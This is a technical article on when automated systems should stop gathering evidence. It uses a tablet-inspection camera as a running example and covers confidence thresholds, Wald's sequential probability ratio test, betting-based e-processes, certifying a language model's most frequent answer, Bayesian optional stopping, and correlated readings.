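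Looping raised accuracy from 58.4 percent after one loop to 72.0 percent after eight, but average confidence rose on both right and wrong answers. On questions with a single correct option, it went from 77 to 87 percent for right answers and from 57 to 66 percent for wrong ones. The gap of about 20 points hardly changed, so the extra loops made it only slightly easier to tell right answers from wrong ones. After eight loops, one wrong answer in five had a confidence of at least 90 percent.

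Calibration was best after the third loop, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 8.2 percent. The ECE rose to 9.3 percent by the eighth loop because confidence kept growing after most answers had stopped changing. Averaging the probabilities from all eight loops cut the ECE to 4.4 percent with almost no loss of accuracy. The loops also made the model better at recognising missing evidence. When the researchers removed the key evidence from a question, the share of firm answers fell from 27.1 percent after one loop to 17.5 percent after eight.

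If a tablet camera's certainty score rises after more processing of the same photograph, the higher score is a weak reason to stop gathering data. The record should show which rounds added data and which only added computation.

### Requiring a stable answer as well

A natural remedy is to require that the answer has also stopped changing. Alyobi, Eltahir and colleagues (2026) propose such a rule in *The Model Knows When to Stop*, for language models that read long documents in pieces. After piece t, the system asks for the current answer and stops if

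c_t ≥ θ and Δ_t ≤ ε

Here c_t is the confidence the system computes from the model's probabilities, and Δ_t is the average change between consecutive answers over the last three rounds. For multiple-choice questions, the change is a distance between the two sets of probabilities. For free text, it depends on how many words the two answers share. The standard settings are θ = 0.995 and ε = 0.05.

To test whether the rule stops too soon, the team hid one fact in a long text and asked about it. They gave 250 such questions to each of five models. With the confidence test alone, the models stopped before reaching the fact in 10.4 percent of cases on average. Adding the stability test cut this to 3.7 percent and raised accuracy from 89.0 to 95.7 percent, but the models processed about 18 percent more text. Gemma-3-27B did worst, still stopping too early in 12 percent of cases.

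Stated confidence did much worse in the same test. Stopping when the model rated its own confidence at 99.5 or more out of 100 was too early in 27.2 percent of cases on average, with rates from 8.4 to 45.6 percent across models. In a separate comparison, the larger Kimi K2.5 had no early stops with either method, so stated confidence can work, but a developer would have to test it for each model.

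The stability test helps most with passing errors, such as a guess that changes when the next piece of text arrives. Alyobi and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot distinguish a settled right answer from a settled wrong one. Lasting errors are common. In the looped model, 60.9 percent of the questions answered wrongly after the last loop had been answered wrongly after every loop. Gan and colleagues also simulated a confidence rule and a stable-answer rule separately, and neither beat using a fixed number of loops. A rule based on changes in all the probabilities did beat it, so measuring stability more finely may help.

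In the tablet plant, the combined rule would protect against a single photograph in which glare happened to hide a defect, but the speckle would still pass both tests as a crack.

A threshold that suits one model may also be wrong for another. In a different test, Qwen3.5 had a median confidence of 0.992 after reading whole documents, while Kimi K2.5 had only 0.873. A threshold of 0.995 halved the text Qwen3.5 processed but reduced Kimi's by just 3 percent. At 0.92, Kimi also processed about half as much text, without losing accuracy. But on the hidden-fact questions, Qwen3.5 at 0.92 stopped too early in about a quarter of cases. If a plant replaces its model, it has to set the threshold again.

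### When a higher threshold helps

It seems obvious that a stricter certainty level should leave fewer errors, but it does so only if the cases it removes are worse than the ones it keeps. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, states the condition exactly. Let A(t) be the accuracy among cases with a score of at least t. For a lower threshold t₁ and a higher one t₂,

A(t₁) = w·A(t₂) + (1 − w)·B

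where w is the share of cases above t₁ that are also above t₂, and B is the accuracy of the cases between the two thresholds. If B is no higher than A(t₂), raising the threshold cannot reduce accuracy. If B is higher, the system discards its better cases. Doku calls such a band an inversion zone. Accuracy never falls as the threshold rises if, and only if, there are no inversion zones.

A threshold can pick out the safer cases as long as the scores rank cases correctly by risk of error, even when the scores are not calibrated. Halving every score would ruin their calibration, but halving the threshold as well would select exactly the same cases. A company needs calibration if it wants to read a score of 0.95 as a 5 percent risk of error.

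In a test on 10,000 hospital stays, a model assigned each stay to a type of care. There were no inversion zones between the five bands of scores that Doku compared. For example, the 424 stays with scores between 0.65 and 0.82 were right 86.1 percent of the time, compared with 93.9 percent for the 233 above 0.82. Accuracy therefore rose with every increase in the threshold, but coverage, the share of cases that the system decides without a person, fell steeply:

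| Threshold | Coverage | Accuracy of the cases kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 34.8% |
| 0.4 | 23% | 64.3% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 86.4% |
| 0.8 | 3% | 93.0% |
| 0.95 | 0.9% | 98.6% |

Other scores fail the condition. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that a small Llama model's majority answers to hard science questions were right only 28.6 percent of the time when agreement was highest. They were right more often when agreement was low, so demanding more agreement would have made the results worse. The relationship between a score and accuracy can even reverse within one model. Althoubi found that in the smaller Qwen3 model, a higher probability for the final answer predicted a correct answer with reasoning off but an error with reasoning on.

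Changes over time can have a similar effect. Doku tested predictions of film ratings, using the number of earlier ratings as the certainty score. For new users, the average error shrank steadily as the system dropped more of its least certain predictions. For later ratings by existing users, whose tastes may have changed, dropping the least certain 10 percent helped slightly, but dropping 25 percent left a larger error than dropping none. A better score in that test was how far predictions differed among five copies of the model trained from different random starts. With that score, dropping more predictions reduced the error steadily except for one small reversal.

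The number of tablets examined is a similar score. It is a reasonable guide to certainty about a batch while the camera and the product stay the same, but after a change of lamp, a large count may only mean that the system has repeated the same error many times. The plant can look for inversion zones by sorting recent cases with known answers into score bands and comparing accuracy across the bands. It should use the scores from when the loop stopped, since the looped model's calibration changed from one round to the next.

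## Stop rules for evidence that is checked repeatedly

A threshold designed for a single look at the data produces more errors when a system checks it after every reading, because each check is another chance to cross it by luck. By convention, a clinical trial counts as a success if a useless treatment would produce such a result no more than 5 percent of the time. In a 1974 note, the statistician Klim McPherson showed that if researchers apply this test ten times as the data come in and stop at the first success, nearly 20 percent of useless treatments pass. Ten separate trials would give 40 percent, but the figure is lower here because each look includes all the earlier data. To bring the overall rate back to 5 percent, the researchers have to use a threshold of 1.07 percent at each of the ten looks.

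The same thing happens with tablets. Suppose the plant accepts a batch once the defect count is so low that a batch with 5 percent defects would do as well no more than 5 percent of the time. A batch would pass with no defects in 59 tablets, one in 93, two in 124, three in 153 or four in 181. Each of these would be a fair test if the plant had chosen it in advance and looked only once. But a system that checks after every tablet and accepts at the first opportunity will accept about 12 percent of batches with 5 percent defects by the 181st tablet, and would eventually accept all of them if it could keep testing forever.

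Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) trace warnings about this practice back to the 1940s in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*. One statistician called it "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954. The warnings had limited effect. The paper cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56 percent admitted checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

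### Wald's test

McPherson's correction works for a planned number of looks. A system that may stop after any reading needs a rule built for that purpose, and Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) is the classic source of one. His sequential probability ratio test compares two hypotheses, here a good batch with 1 percent defects and a bad one with 5 percent. After each tablet, the system computes

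Λ = P(results so far | good) / P(results so far | bad)

It accepts the batch when Λ reaches an upper boundary A, rejects it when Λ falls to a lower boundary B, and otherwise draws another tablet.

The boundaries follow from a short argument, which Lehmann (2012) gives in *Selected Works of E. L. Lehmann*. Take any run of results that ends in acceptance. Because Λ has reached A, that run is at least A times as probable with a good batch as with a bad one. Adding up all such runs gives

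P(accept | good) ≥ A · P(accept | bad)

Let a be the tolerable risk of accepting a bad batch and b the tolerable risk of rejecting a good one. If the test has exactly these risks, the inequality becomes 1 − b ≥ A·a, so A can be at most (1 − b)/a. The same argument for runs that end in rejection shows that B must be at least b/(1 − a). Wald's proposal was to use these limits as the boundaries:

A = (1 − b)/a and B = b/(1 − a)

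They are slightly approximate because the last reading usually carries Λ a little past the boundary. The resulting risks can exceed their targets only slightly. With targets of 1 and 5 percent, they are at most 1.05 and 5.05 percent.

### The test on the tablets

Suppose the plant tolerates a 1 percent risk of accepting a bad batch and a 5 percent risk of rejecting a good one. Then A = 0.95/0.01 = 95 and B = 0.05/0.99, or about 0.0505. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the system can keep a running score:

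- A sound tablet adds ln(0.99/0.95), or about 0.041.
- A defective tablet subtracts ln(0.05/0.01), or about 1.61.
- The system accepts at ln 95, or about 4.55, and rejects at ln 0.0505, or about −2.99.

A run without defects reaches 4.55 at the 111th tablet. One defect cancels the gain from 39 sound tablets, so a run with one defect doesn't reach 4.55 until the 151st.

Two defective tablets together subtract 3.22 from the score. If the second appears by the seventh tablet, the sound tablets have not added enough to keep the score above −2.99, and the system rejects the batch. If it appears later, the two defects only prolong the sampling.

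| Defects so far | Reject if the latest one came by tablet | Otherwise accept at tablet, if no more appear |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | n/a | 111 |
| 1 | Never | 151 |
| 2 | 7 | 191 |
| 3 | 47 | 231 |
| 4 | 87 | 271 |

A whole batch can be rejected after two defects in the first seven tablets because this happens with 4.4 percent of bad batches but only 0.2 percent of good ones.

Adding up the probabilities of all possible runs gives the test's real error rates. The test accepts about 1 percent of bad batches, as planned, and rejects about 3 percent of good ones, below the 5 percent allowed. The false rejection rate is lower than the limit because a defect moves the score so far that it usually lands well beyond the rejection boundary.

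The calculation assumes that the camera makes no mistakes. If it misses 10 percent of defects and raises a false alarm on 0.5 percent of sound tablets, a good batch will appear to have 1.4 percent defects and a bad one just under 5 percent. The plant should use these apparent rates in the formula. If no defects appear, testing then stops after 124 tablets instead of 111.

The tablets must also be a random sample of the batch. The International Organization for Standardization's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* (2017) warns that a representative sample is much harder to draw sequentially if a batch combines parts from different sources. If the first 111 tablets all come from the start of the production run, they may provide little information about the end. Correlated readings, such as repeated photographs of one tablet, also invalidate the calculation because it treats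 each reading as independent evidence.

### How much the test saves

The plant could instead inspect a fixed number of tablets. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes one such plan for a lot of 1,000 items: inspect 134 and accept the lot if no more than three are defective. This plan accepts about 97 percent of lots with 1 percent defects and just under 8 percent of lots with 5 percent defects. To accept only 1 percent of large batches with 5 percent defects, while still accepting 95 percent of batches with 1 percent defects, the plant would need to inspect 259 tablets and allow up to five defective ones.

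Wald's test needs about 176 tablets on average for a good batch and 86 for a bad one, which is roughly a third and two thirds fewer than a fixed-sample test needs. Lehmann gives a theorem that no other test with the same error rates, sequential or fixed, has a smaller average sample size under either hypothesis.

Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, worked out the savings for an idealised case in which evidence arrives in a smooth, noisy stream. When the two tolerable risks are equal, the sequential test saves between 36 and 75 percent of the average sample. The saving grows as the required accuracy rises:

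| Probability of a correct decision | Average saving |
|---|---|
| 80% | 41% |
| 90% | 46% |
| 95% | 51% |
| 99% | 58% |
| 99.9% | 64% |

Savings near 75 percent require extremely small risks, and even 74 percent would need an error probability of about 2 in 10⁴⁰. If the two risks differ, the saving under the slower hypothesis can fall almost to zero. For good batches, the saving in the tablet example is slightly below the 36 percent minimum, partly because the risks differ and partly because rare defects make the score jump.

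These averages are for batches whose defect rate matches one of the two hypotheses. A batch with a rate between them can take much longer. At a defect rate of 2.5 percent, the gains from sound tablets and the losses from defects almost cancel out, so the score can stay between the boundaries for a long time. Such a batch needs about 247 tablets on average, and about one in six such batches would still be undecided after 400. A sequential test can even need more observations on average than a fixed one. In Lehmann's example, a fixed test needs 160 observations to distinguish rates of 40 and 60 percent with error risks of 0.5 percent, while Wald's test averages 170 if the true rate is 50 percent.

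Wald's classical test has no upper limit on sample size, so ISO adds one. Its plans require a decision at that limit, made by comparing the defect count with a number fixed beforehand, and the published error rates already allow for this. A plant that hands undecided batches to a person can instead stop Wald's test at its collection limit. Stopping without a decision cannot increase the number of wrong automatic acceptances or rejections. With a limit of 400, about 2 percent of good batches would go to a person.

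ISO also forbids inspectors from switching between a fixed and a sequential plan during an inspection, since a choice influenced by the results can drastically change the error rates. It considers sequential plans suitable only when inspecting an item is expensive compared with the overheads. This is a real objection for the tablet camera, because if a photograph costs almost nothing, inspecting 259 tablets every time may be simpler than using a sequential plan to photograph a hundred fewer. The case for Wald's test is stronger if each reading destroys the tablet or takes an hour in a laboratory.

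### Evidence as winnings

Wald's test requires the plant to fix its stop rule in advance. A newer family of methods keeps its error guarantee even if someone stops or continues collecting data for unplanned reasons. Ramdas and colleagues explain these methods in terms of betting.

Imagine a gambler who wants to discredit the hypothesis that the batch is bad. She starts with 1 euro and stakes all her money on each tablet. If the tablet is sound, her money is multiplied by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042. If it is defective, it is multiplied by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. With a bad batch this bet is exactly fair, because the average multiplier is

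0.95 × (0.99/0.95) + 0.05 × (0.01/0.05) = 0.99 + 0.01 = 1

With a good batch, the bet favours her and her money tends to grow. Her wealth is therefore a measure of the evidence against the hypothesis. One run might go as follows:

| Tablets | What happens | Multiplier | Wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | All sound | 1.042⁴⁰ ≈ 5.21 | 5.21 |
| 41 | Defective | 0.2 | 1.04 |
| 42–81 | All sound | 5.21 | 5.42 |
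| 82–152 | All sound | 1.042⁷¹ ≈ 18.7 | 101 |

Suppose the system accepts the batch when her wealth reaches 100 euros. If the batch is bad, the game is fair, so no stopping strategy can raise her expected wealth above the 1 euro she started with. If she stops on reaching 100 euros, her expected wealth is at least 100 times the probability of getting there, so that probability is at most 1 percent, however long she plays. Ville's inequality, from 1939, gives the general result that the probability of her wealth ever reaching 1/α in a fair game is at most α.

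Statisticians call such a wealth record an e-process if its expected value is at most 1 under the hypothesis at every possible stopping time. The same bet works against batches with more than 5 percent defects, because the gambler then loses money on average. To reject batches, the system runs a second bet against the hypothesis that the batch is good. In this bet, a defect multiplies the wealth by 5 and a sound tablet multiplies it by about 0.96. The system rejects the batch when the wealth reaches 20 euros, which limits the chance of rejecting a good batch to 5 percent.

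The gambler's wealth in the first bet is Wald's Λ. The threshold is 100 rather than his 95, so a run without defects takes 112 tablets instead of 111. The extra freedom has little downside in this problem, but in others it can make a test less likely to detect a real difference.

The gambler can change her bet between tablets, as long as she does it before she sees the next result. If she is unsure what defect rate to expect in a good batch, she can divide her money among several bets. That would help with a batch at 2 percent defects, where the bet above makes money only slowly. But she cannot play several games and report only the most successful, and she cannot report her highest past wealth as her present wealth. If she had 200 euros last week and has 3 now, a decision based on her present wealth must use 3.

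She should also never risk everything on one outcome. If she assumed that good batches have no defects at all, the first defect would multiply her wealth by zero, and no later evidence could restore it.

### Certifying a language model's most frequent answer

Developers have applied sequential tests to language models, treating each sampled answer as a new reading. The usual majority vote takes a fixed 40 to 64 samples per question. Lee, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSol*, used Wald's test to stop sooner and reported comparable accuracy with much less computation.

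A tablet is either sound or defective, but a model may give hundreds of different free-form answers to a hard question, and nobody has a complete list of them. The most probable answer might not have appeared yet.

Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, address this with a test that certifies one answer as the model's single most probable answer. The user chooses this target answer and a tolerable error rate ε before sampling begins. Each new sample then goes through these steps:

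1. The system compares the target with its closest rival so far, using a bet. For a stake λ between 0 and 1, the wealth is (1 + λ)^(votes for the target) × (1 − λ)^(votes for the rival). It must reach 3/ε.
2. It computes a lower bound L on the probability that the model gives the target answer.
3. It computes an upper bound U on the probability of any answer that has not appeared yet.
4. If the wealth is high enough and L is greater than U, it stops and certifies the target. Otherwise it draws another sample.

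With ε = 5 percent, the wealth in the first step must reach 60. If λ is 0.5 and the rival has 2 votes, 13 votes for the target bring the wealth to only 1.5¹³ × 0.5² ≈ 49, while 14 bring it to about 73. Votes for other answers don't change the wealth. The best value of λ depends on the unknown probabilities, so CITE divides its wealth among several values.

The upper bound U is the smallest value of u for which (1 − u)ᵗ/u ≤ ε/3, where t is the number of samples. U is about 35 percent after 12 samples and about 12 percent after 50. The model could therefore give the same answer 12 times while another answer still had a probability of nearly 35 percent. This matters only if the target's lower bound is no higher than U.

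The system can certify falsely only if the bet against a rival wins by luck, the lower bound is too high, or the upper bound is too low. Each of these has a probability of at most ε/3, so the probability of a false certification is at most ε, whenever the system stops.

In simulations where the target was not the most probable answer, CITE never certified it. The researchers also tested language models with the second most frequent answer as the target. The false certification rate was at most 1.2 percent in all but one combination of model and test. In that combination it was 5.2 percent, the highest rate for any of the methods compared, but within random error of the 5 percent limit.

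The number of samples CITE needs depends heavily on how concentrated the answers are. On ER-REASON, a set of emergency-room cases, the model Qwen3-30B usually repeated the same answer, and CITE certified an answer in at least 98 percent of cases after about 12 samples on average. A fixed-sample test with a standard correction for multiple comparisons certified only 11 percent, even with 256 samples or more. In a simulation with more scattered answers, CITE needed about 234 samples on average and left 7 percent of runs undecided after 512. When two answers were nearly tied, it seldom certified either within the limits tested.

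*Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) explains that an earlier method, MMC, certifies an answer only if it has an absolute majority of the votes. CITE's condition is easier to meet because the answer only has to be the most frequent, which is possible with only 30 percent of the votes. On a set of science problems for which one model gave about 250 different answers each, CITE certified answers to roughly twice as many problems as MMC.

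The guarantee holds only if the samples are independent draws from the same model with the same input, and the target does not depend on the samples that the test counts. A developer could easily break either condition. A system that draws 20 answers, picks the most common one as its target and feeds the same 20 into CITE has in effect tested every answer and reported the one that did best. It could instead choose the target from a separate first sample and then start the count from zero.

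Even a valid certificate shows only which answer the model gives most often. As Ota and colleagues stress, that answer may still be wrong.

### The Bayesian reply

Many Bayesians disagree that repeated looks are a problem. In their view, a posterior probability reflects what the evidence supports, and the same tablets provide the same evidence whether or not the plant planned to stop there. If the posterior probability that a batch is good is 99 percent, they consider the number of earlier checks irrelevant.

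There is a strong case that posterior odds keep their meaning even when sampling stops as soon as they reach a threshold. De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, repeat a simulation by the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder. He generated 20,000 data sets under each of two hypotheses and, in each, kept sampling until the posterior odds reached 10 to 1 in either direction or the sample size reached 25. Among runs that ended with odds of about 10 to 1 for a hypothesis, that hypothesis was true about ten times as often as the other.

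Rouder's result is consistent with McPherson's because the two concern different error rates. McPherson's figure is the share of useless treatments that pass, while Rouder's is the share of passes that are mistakes. A plant needs both figures, the first to know how well its test catches bad batches and the second to know what share of the batches it has released are bad.

The two approaches can use the same stopping rule. Lehmann shows that, for two fixed hypotheses, Wald's test amounts to sampling until the posterior probability leaves a certain interval. The approaches differ on how to choose that interval and what guarantee to give for it.

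The Bayesian guarantee depends on the prior. Suppose that nine batches in ten are good, and the plant accepts a batch once the posterior probability that it is good reaches 99 percent. The prior odds are 9 to 1 and acceptance requires 99 to 1, so the tablet results must raise the odds by a factor of 11. If no defects appear, this happens at the 59th tablet. If the prior is right, about 1 percent of accepted batches will be bad.

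Suppose a supplier changes an ingredient and only half of the batches are good. The system still accepts at a factor of about 11, but the true odds that an accepted batch is good are 11 to 1 instead of 99 to 1. About 8 percent of accepted batches will be bad, while the system still reports 99 percent certainty.

Wald's test would still accept only about 1 percent of the bad batches, because its boundaries do not depend on the prior. But it does not limit the share of accepted batches that are bad. If nine batches in ten were bad, bad batches would make up about 8 percent of those accepted. No stop rule can keep that share low without some knowledge of how common bad batches are.

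De Heide and Grünwald's objection applies to priors that researchers choose for convenience. Rouder's simulation drew the true effects from the same prior that the analysis used, which guaranteed that the prior was correct. In practice, researchers often use a standard prior that nobody believes literally. When de Heide and Grünwald fixed the true values instead of drawing them from the prior, the odds generally lost their calibration under early stopping. Some standard priors also depend on the sample size or other features of the data. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) states that the posterior odds stay calibrated at any stopping time only if the prior does not depend on that time.

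The meaning of a posterior threshold also depends on which event the probability describes. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) describes a method that stops sampling a language model once the posterior probability that an answer is "safe" passes a set level. An answer counts as safe if it is correct or if full sampling would also have ended in a wrong answer. This is a sensible way to save computing time, but an answer that is 95 percent likely to be safe may be less than 95 percent likely to be correct.

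### Stopping at the first crossing

*Seeing Is Not Enough* (Liu and Wang, October 2026) shows how a posterior behaves when a system stops as soon as the posterior crosses the required level. Liu and Wang built a system for traditional Chinese medicine that starts from a photograph of the tongue and a pulse reading, then asks about symptoms one at a time, updating the probabilities of 33 possible syndromes after each answer. They compared the accuracy of the leading syndrome when it first crossed a threshold with the accuracy of cases that were above the threshold after all 32 questions.

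| Threshold | Cases that ever crossed it | Accuracy at first crossing | Cases above it after all questions | Accuracy of those cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 78.4% | 69.1% | 60.0% | 79.7% |
| 80% | 44.9% | 84.4% | 34.3% | 89.8% |
| 90% | 27.6% | 92.0% | 21.0% | 94.9% |
| 95% | 16.5% | 95.8% | 12.4% | 97.3% |

The first-crossing accuracy is above the threshold in every row, as Bayesians would predict. A system that stops at an 80 percent threshold should be right at least 80 percent of the time, and this one was right 84.4 percent of the time. The first-crossing accuracy is also the lower figure in every row, but this does not necessarily mean that stopping early damaged the score.

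The gap between the two accuracies also does not measure the harm from stopping early, because the groups contain different cases. Almost a quarter of the cases that crossed the 80 percent threshold had fallen back below it by the last question, so they count only in the first group. The remaining cases could have probabilities well above 80 percent by then, so one would expect them to be right more often.

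Early stopping greatly reduced questioning in the cases where it was possible. Liu and Wang assigned each of the 32 questions a cost, for a total of 33.2. Cases that crossed the 80 percent threshold did so at an average cost of 3.7, but more than half never crossed it, so the average over all cases was about 20.

The researchers also tried a stricter rule. After a syndrome crossed its threshold, the system had to ask one more question and could report the case only if the same syndrome stayed above the threshold. In this test, each syndrome had its own threshold. The extra question cut the share of cases reported from 9.1 to 8.4 percent and raised their accuracy only from 97.7 to 97.9 percent, because a confirming answer adds little when the probabilities are already close to correct.

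These conditions were unusually favourable to the posterior. The photographs were real, but the researchers assigned the syndromes and simulated the pulses and the patients' answers. The system learned how symptoms relate to syndromes from cases made by the same simulator, which real patients would not match so closely. Liu and Wang tested one such mismatch by swapping "absent" and "marked" with a probability of 20 percent whenever a simulated patient gave either answer. Accuracy after all the questions fell from 65.5 to 51.3 percent. The system updated in the same way in both runs, so the loss came entirely from answers that no longer matched what it had learned.

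## When more data cannot settle the case

The tests in the previous section work only if each reading adds new evidence. If it doesn't, the certainty score may stall below the required level or rise above it without justification. This can happen when the readings share an error, the item itself is ambiguous, or its true value is very close to the limit.

Whether more data would help depends on which data the system can get. Suppose a camera sees only the tops of the tablets, and a fault in the press sometimes cracks the underside. The system could take a thousand photographs from above without detecting the crack, but one from below would show it. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) distinguishes uncertainty that more of the same data would remove, uncertainty that only a different source of data would remove, as in the tablet example, and randomness that no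 data would remove. Young also proves that disagreement among separately trained copies of a model, a common measure of uncertainty, can shrink to zero while the model still lacks the evidence it needs. In the tablet plant, the copies could all agree without any evidence about the underside, because they would all have learned from the same views of the top.

### Readings that share an error

Suppose the camera photographs one tablet ten times under the same glare. Part of the error comes from the glare and is identical in every photograph, while the rest varies at random. Let σ² be the variance of the error in one photograph and ρ the share of it that all the photographs have in common. ρ is then also the correlation between any two of them. The average of n photographs has the variance

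σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

More photographs shrink the second term but not the first. The average of n independent photographs would have the variance σ²/n, so the correlated ones are worth only

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.4, ten photographs are worth 10/4.6, or about 2.2. As n grows, the value approaches 1/ρ, so no number of photographs is worth more than 2.5. Six are worth 2 and 36 are worth 2.4. The eleventh photograph adds less than 0.03 of an independent one.

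The correlation can be even higher when one language model rates the same item several times. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven models judge whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer, ten times per item. On the main set of questions, the correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

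They also simulated a majority vote among ten ratings from a model with a 15 percent false acceptance rate and a 10 percent false rejection rate:

| Correlation between ratings | Accuracy of one rating | Accuracy of the majority of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.3% | 99.6% |
| 0.25 | 86.5% | 92.7% |
| 0.50 | 86.4% | 88.5% |
| 0.75 | 86.2% | 86.7% |
| 0.90 | 86.5% | 86.5% |

Using different models adds less evidence than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave 1,000 language questions to nine models from seven families. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, while nine independent voters of the same quality would almost always have been right. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes barely helped. Some of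 the shared errors may reflect ambiguous questions, because the "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, who disagreed about many of the questions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a somewhat lower correlation in another panel, whose ten models were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones.

### Two claims that a certificate can make

Correlation also affects what a certificate from a sequential test means. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026), in *Realized versus Population Reliability*, distinguish two claims. The narrow claim is that a model favours a certain answer to one question. The broad claim is that it favours its chosen answers on average across all questions of that type. A test based on an e-process, the record of winnings from the previous section, limits the error rate for only the narrow claim, because asking one question repeatedly reveals little about the others.

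In one experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 30 times each of 150 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The first ten answers to each problem determined which answer to test, and the other 20 were used to test whether the model gave that answer more than half the time. With a nominal error rate of 5 percent, the test certified an answer on 24 percent of the problems.

These certificates look sound as narrow claims, because each concerned a problem where the chosen answer got more than half of the 20 test answers. But across the whole set, the chosen answers got less than half of the test answers on average, so anyone who read a single certificate as a claim about average reliability would have reached the wrong conclusion on 24 percent of the problems. That figure shows that the 5 percent limit doesn't apply to claims about average reliability, but it doesn't estimate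 the error rate of a test of such claims. Estimating that rate would take many repetitions of the whole experiment.

The remedy is to count independent units. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe treat each problem as one unit and place one bet per problem, based on its average result. This test certified nothing when they applied it to repeated resamples of the AIME data. For a fixed total number of answers, the most precise plan is to take one answer each from as many problems as possible.

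More than one reading per unit makes sense only if a new unit has a cost of its own. If a new unit costs c_u and each reading costs c_r, the best number of readings per unit is about

n* = √( (c_u/c_r) · (1 − ρ)/ρ )

Suppose the tablet plant is estimating an average over the batch, and fetching a new tablet costs ten times as much as taking a photograph. If photographs of the same tablet have a correlation of 0.4, n* is √15, so the plant should take about four photographs of each tablet. If the question is whether one particular tablet is sound, the independent units are lighting conditions or camera angles rather than tablets.

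Correlation does not always lead to a wrong conclusion. It was nearly as high on GSM8K, a set of easier school problems, as on AIME (0.44 against 0.48), but on GSM8K the model repeated itself so consistently that the narrow and broad claims were both true for almost every problem.

### Items without a clear answer

Some items have no right answer until someone supplies a missing fact or a clearer definition. If a specification forbids "visible chips" without giving a size, inspectors may disagree about a tiny chip however sharp the photograph is.

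Certainty scores are poor at detecting this. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) wrote 539 questions in three versions each for *Why Don't You Know?*. One version had a single right answer, another had several acceptable answers, and the third left out a detail needed to answer it. They gave the questions to five language models and computed 16 uncertainty scores.

When the detail was missing, the models hardly ever responded with a clarifying question. They answered consistently under one interpretation, so they appeared less uncertain than on ordinary questions they got wrong. When several answers were acceptable, the scores overstated uncertainty. A model that divides its probability evenly among N valid answers gives each only 1/N, which looks like ignorance even if the model has learned them all.

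A data-gathering loop would therefore stop too soon on a vague question and might run to its collection limit on a question with many good answers. If the question is vague, the system should ask for clarification. If it has many good answers, the system should count any valid answer as correct before measuring agreement.

In the tablet plant, the simplest check is to have several trained inspectors judge the same doubtful tablets separately. If they split evenly on sharp photographs, the plant needs a better definition of a defect.

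### True values close to the limit

Even independent readings of a well-defined quantity may fail to settle a case. Suppose the plant replaces its grey zone between 1 and 5 percent defects with a single limit of 3 percent, and wants a 95 percent interval that excludes the limit. For a true defect rate p, this takes roughly

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / (p − 0.03)²

tablets:

| True defect rate | Tablets needed |
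|---|---|
| 5% | 460 |
| 4% | 1,500 |
| 3.5% | 5,200 |
| 3.1% | 115,000 |

Halving the distance to the limit roughly quadruples the number of tablets needed. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found the same problem in Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. Correlation between votes hardly mattered there, but many chatbots were so nearly tied that separating them would take a great many votes.

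A stop rule can also be built so that it never ends near the limit. In *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, Fletcher and Stevenson (2026) studied reviews of medical tests, in which reviewers read published studies one by one and update an estimate of the test's accuracy. The reviewers might want to know whether the test detects at least 75 percent of sick people. One rule, Harmonic Shrinkage, puts a band around this limit and narrows it with each relevant study. Reading stops once all the estimates so far lie outside the band on the same side. If the estimate is 77 percent after one study and 74 percent after the next, the rule can never stop the reading, because those two estimates are on opposite sides of the limit.

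In practice this was rare, since the rule stopped for 97.8 percent of the 135 review questions. Its bigger fault was stopping too soon. It reached the same conclusion as the complete evidence for only 80.7 percent of the 135 questions. A second rule, which stops when a 95 percent interval excludes the limit, stopped for 77.8 percent of the questions and agreed with the complete evidence for 92.6 percent of all 135.

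Never stopping was often the right result. The published figures imply that for 42 percent of the questions, the interval still contained the limit after all the studies had been included. The second rule checks an ordinary interval after every study without correcting for the repeated checks, and it stopped early on about half of these questions.

### Collection limits and futility rules

The simplest way to end a fruitless search is a collection limit. Setting one doesn't require a model of the evidence, but it helps to know when further readings stop adding much information. If photographs of a tablet have a correlation of 0.4, the first four provide as much information as 1.8 independent photographs, and taking more could never raise that above 2.5, so the system could stop at four and change the lighting. But because the same limit applies to every case, the system uses its full allowance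 on hopeless cases and stops too early on others that one more reading would have settled.

A futility rule ends a case early if further readings are unlikely to change the outcome. The simplest version needs only arithmetic. Suppose the plant uses Wald's test with a limit of 400 tablets and has found 8 defects in the first 350. The running score is about 1.2, and acceptance requires 4.55. Even if the last 50 tablets were all sound, they would add only 2.1, so the batch can no longer pass. It could still fail, but that would take at least three more defects in those 50 tablets. This is unlikely given the average so far of about one in 44, so the plant may as well hand the batch over now.

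The certainty score alone is not enough to decide whether to gather more data. Two tablets may both score 0.90, one because of glare that another lamp would remove and the other because of a chip of debatable size. Another photograph is worth taking only for the first. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) proves a general version of this for language models that can call outside tools. Even an exact measure of how good the current evidence is would not be enough, because the decision also depends on how much the next tool is likely to add and what resources it would use.

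### How ACTMED decides against another test

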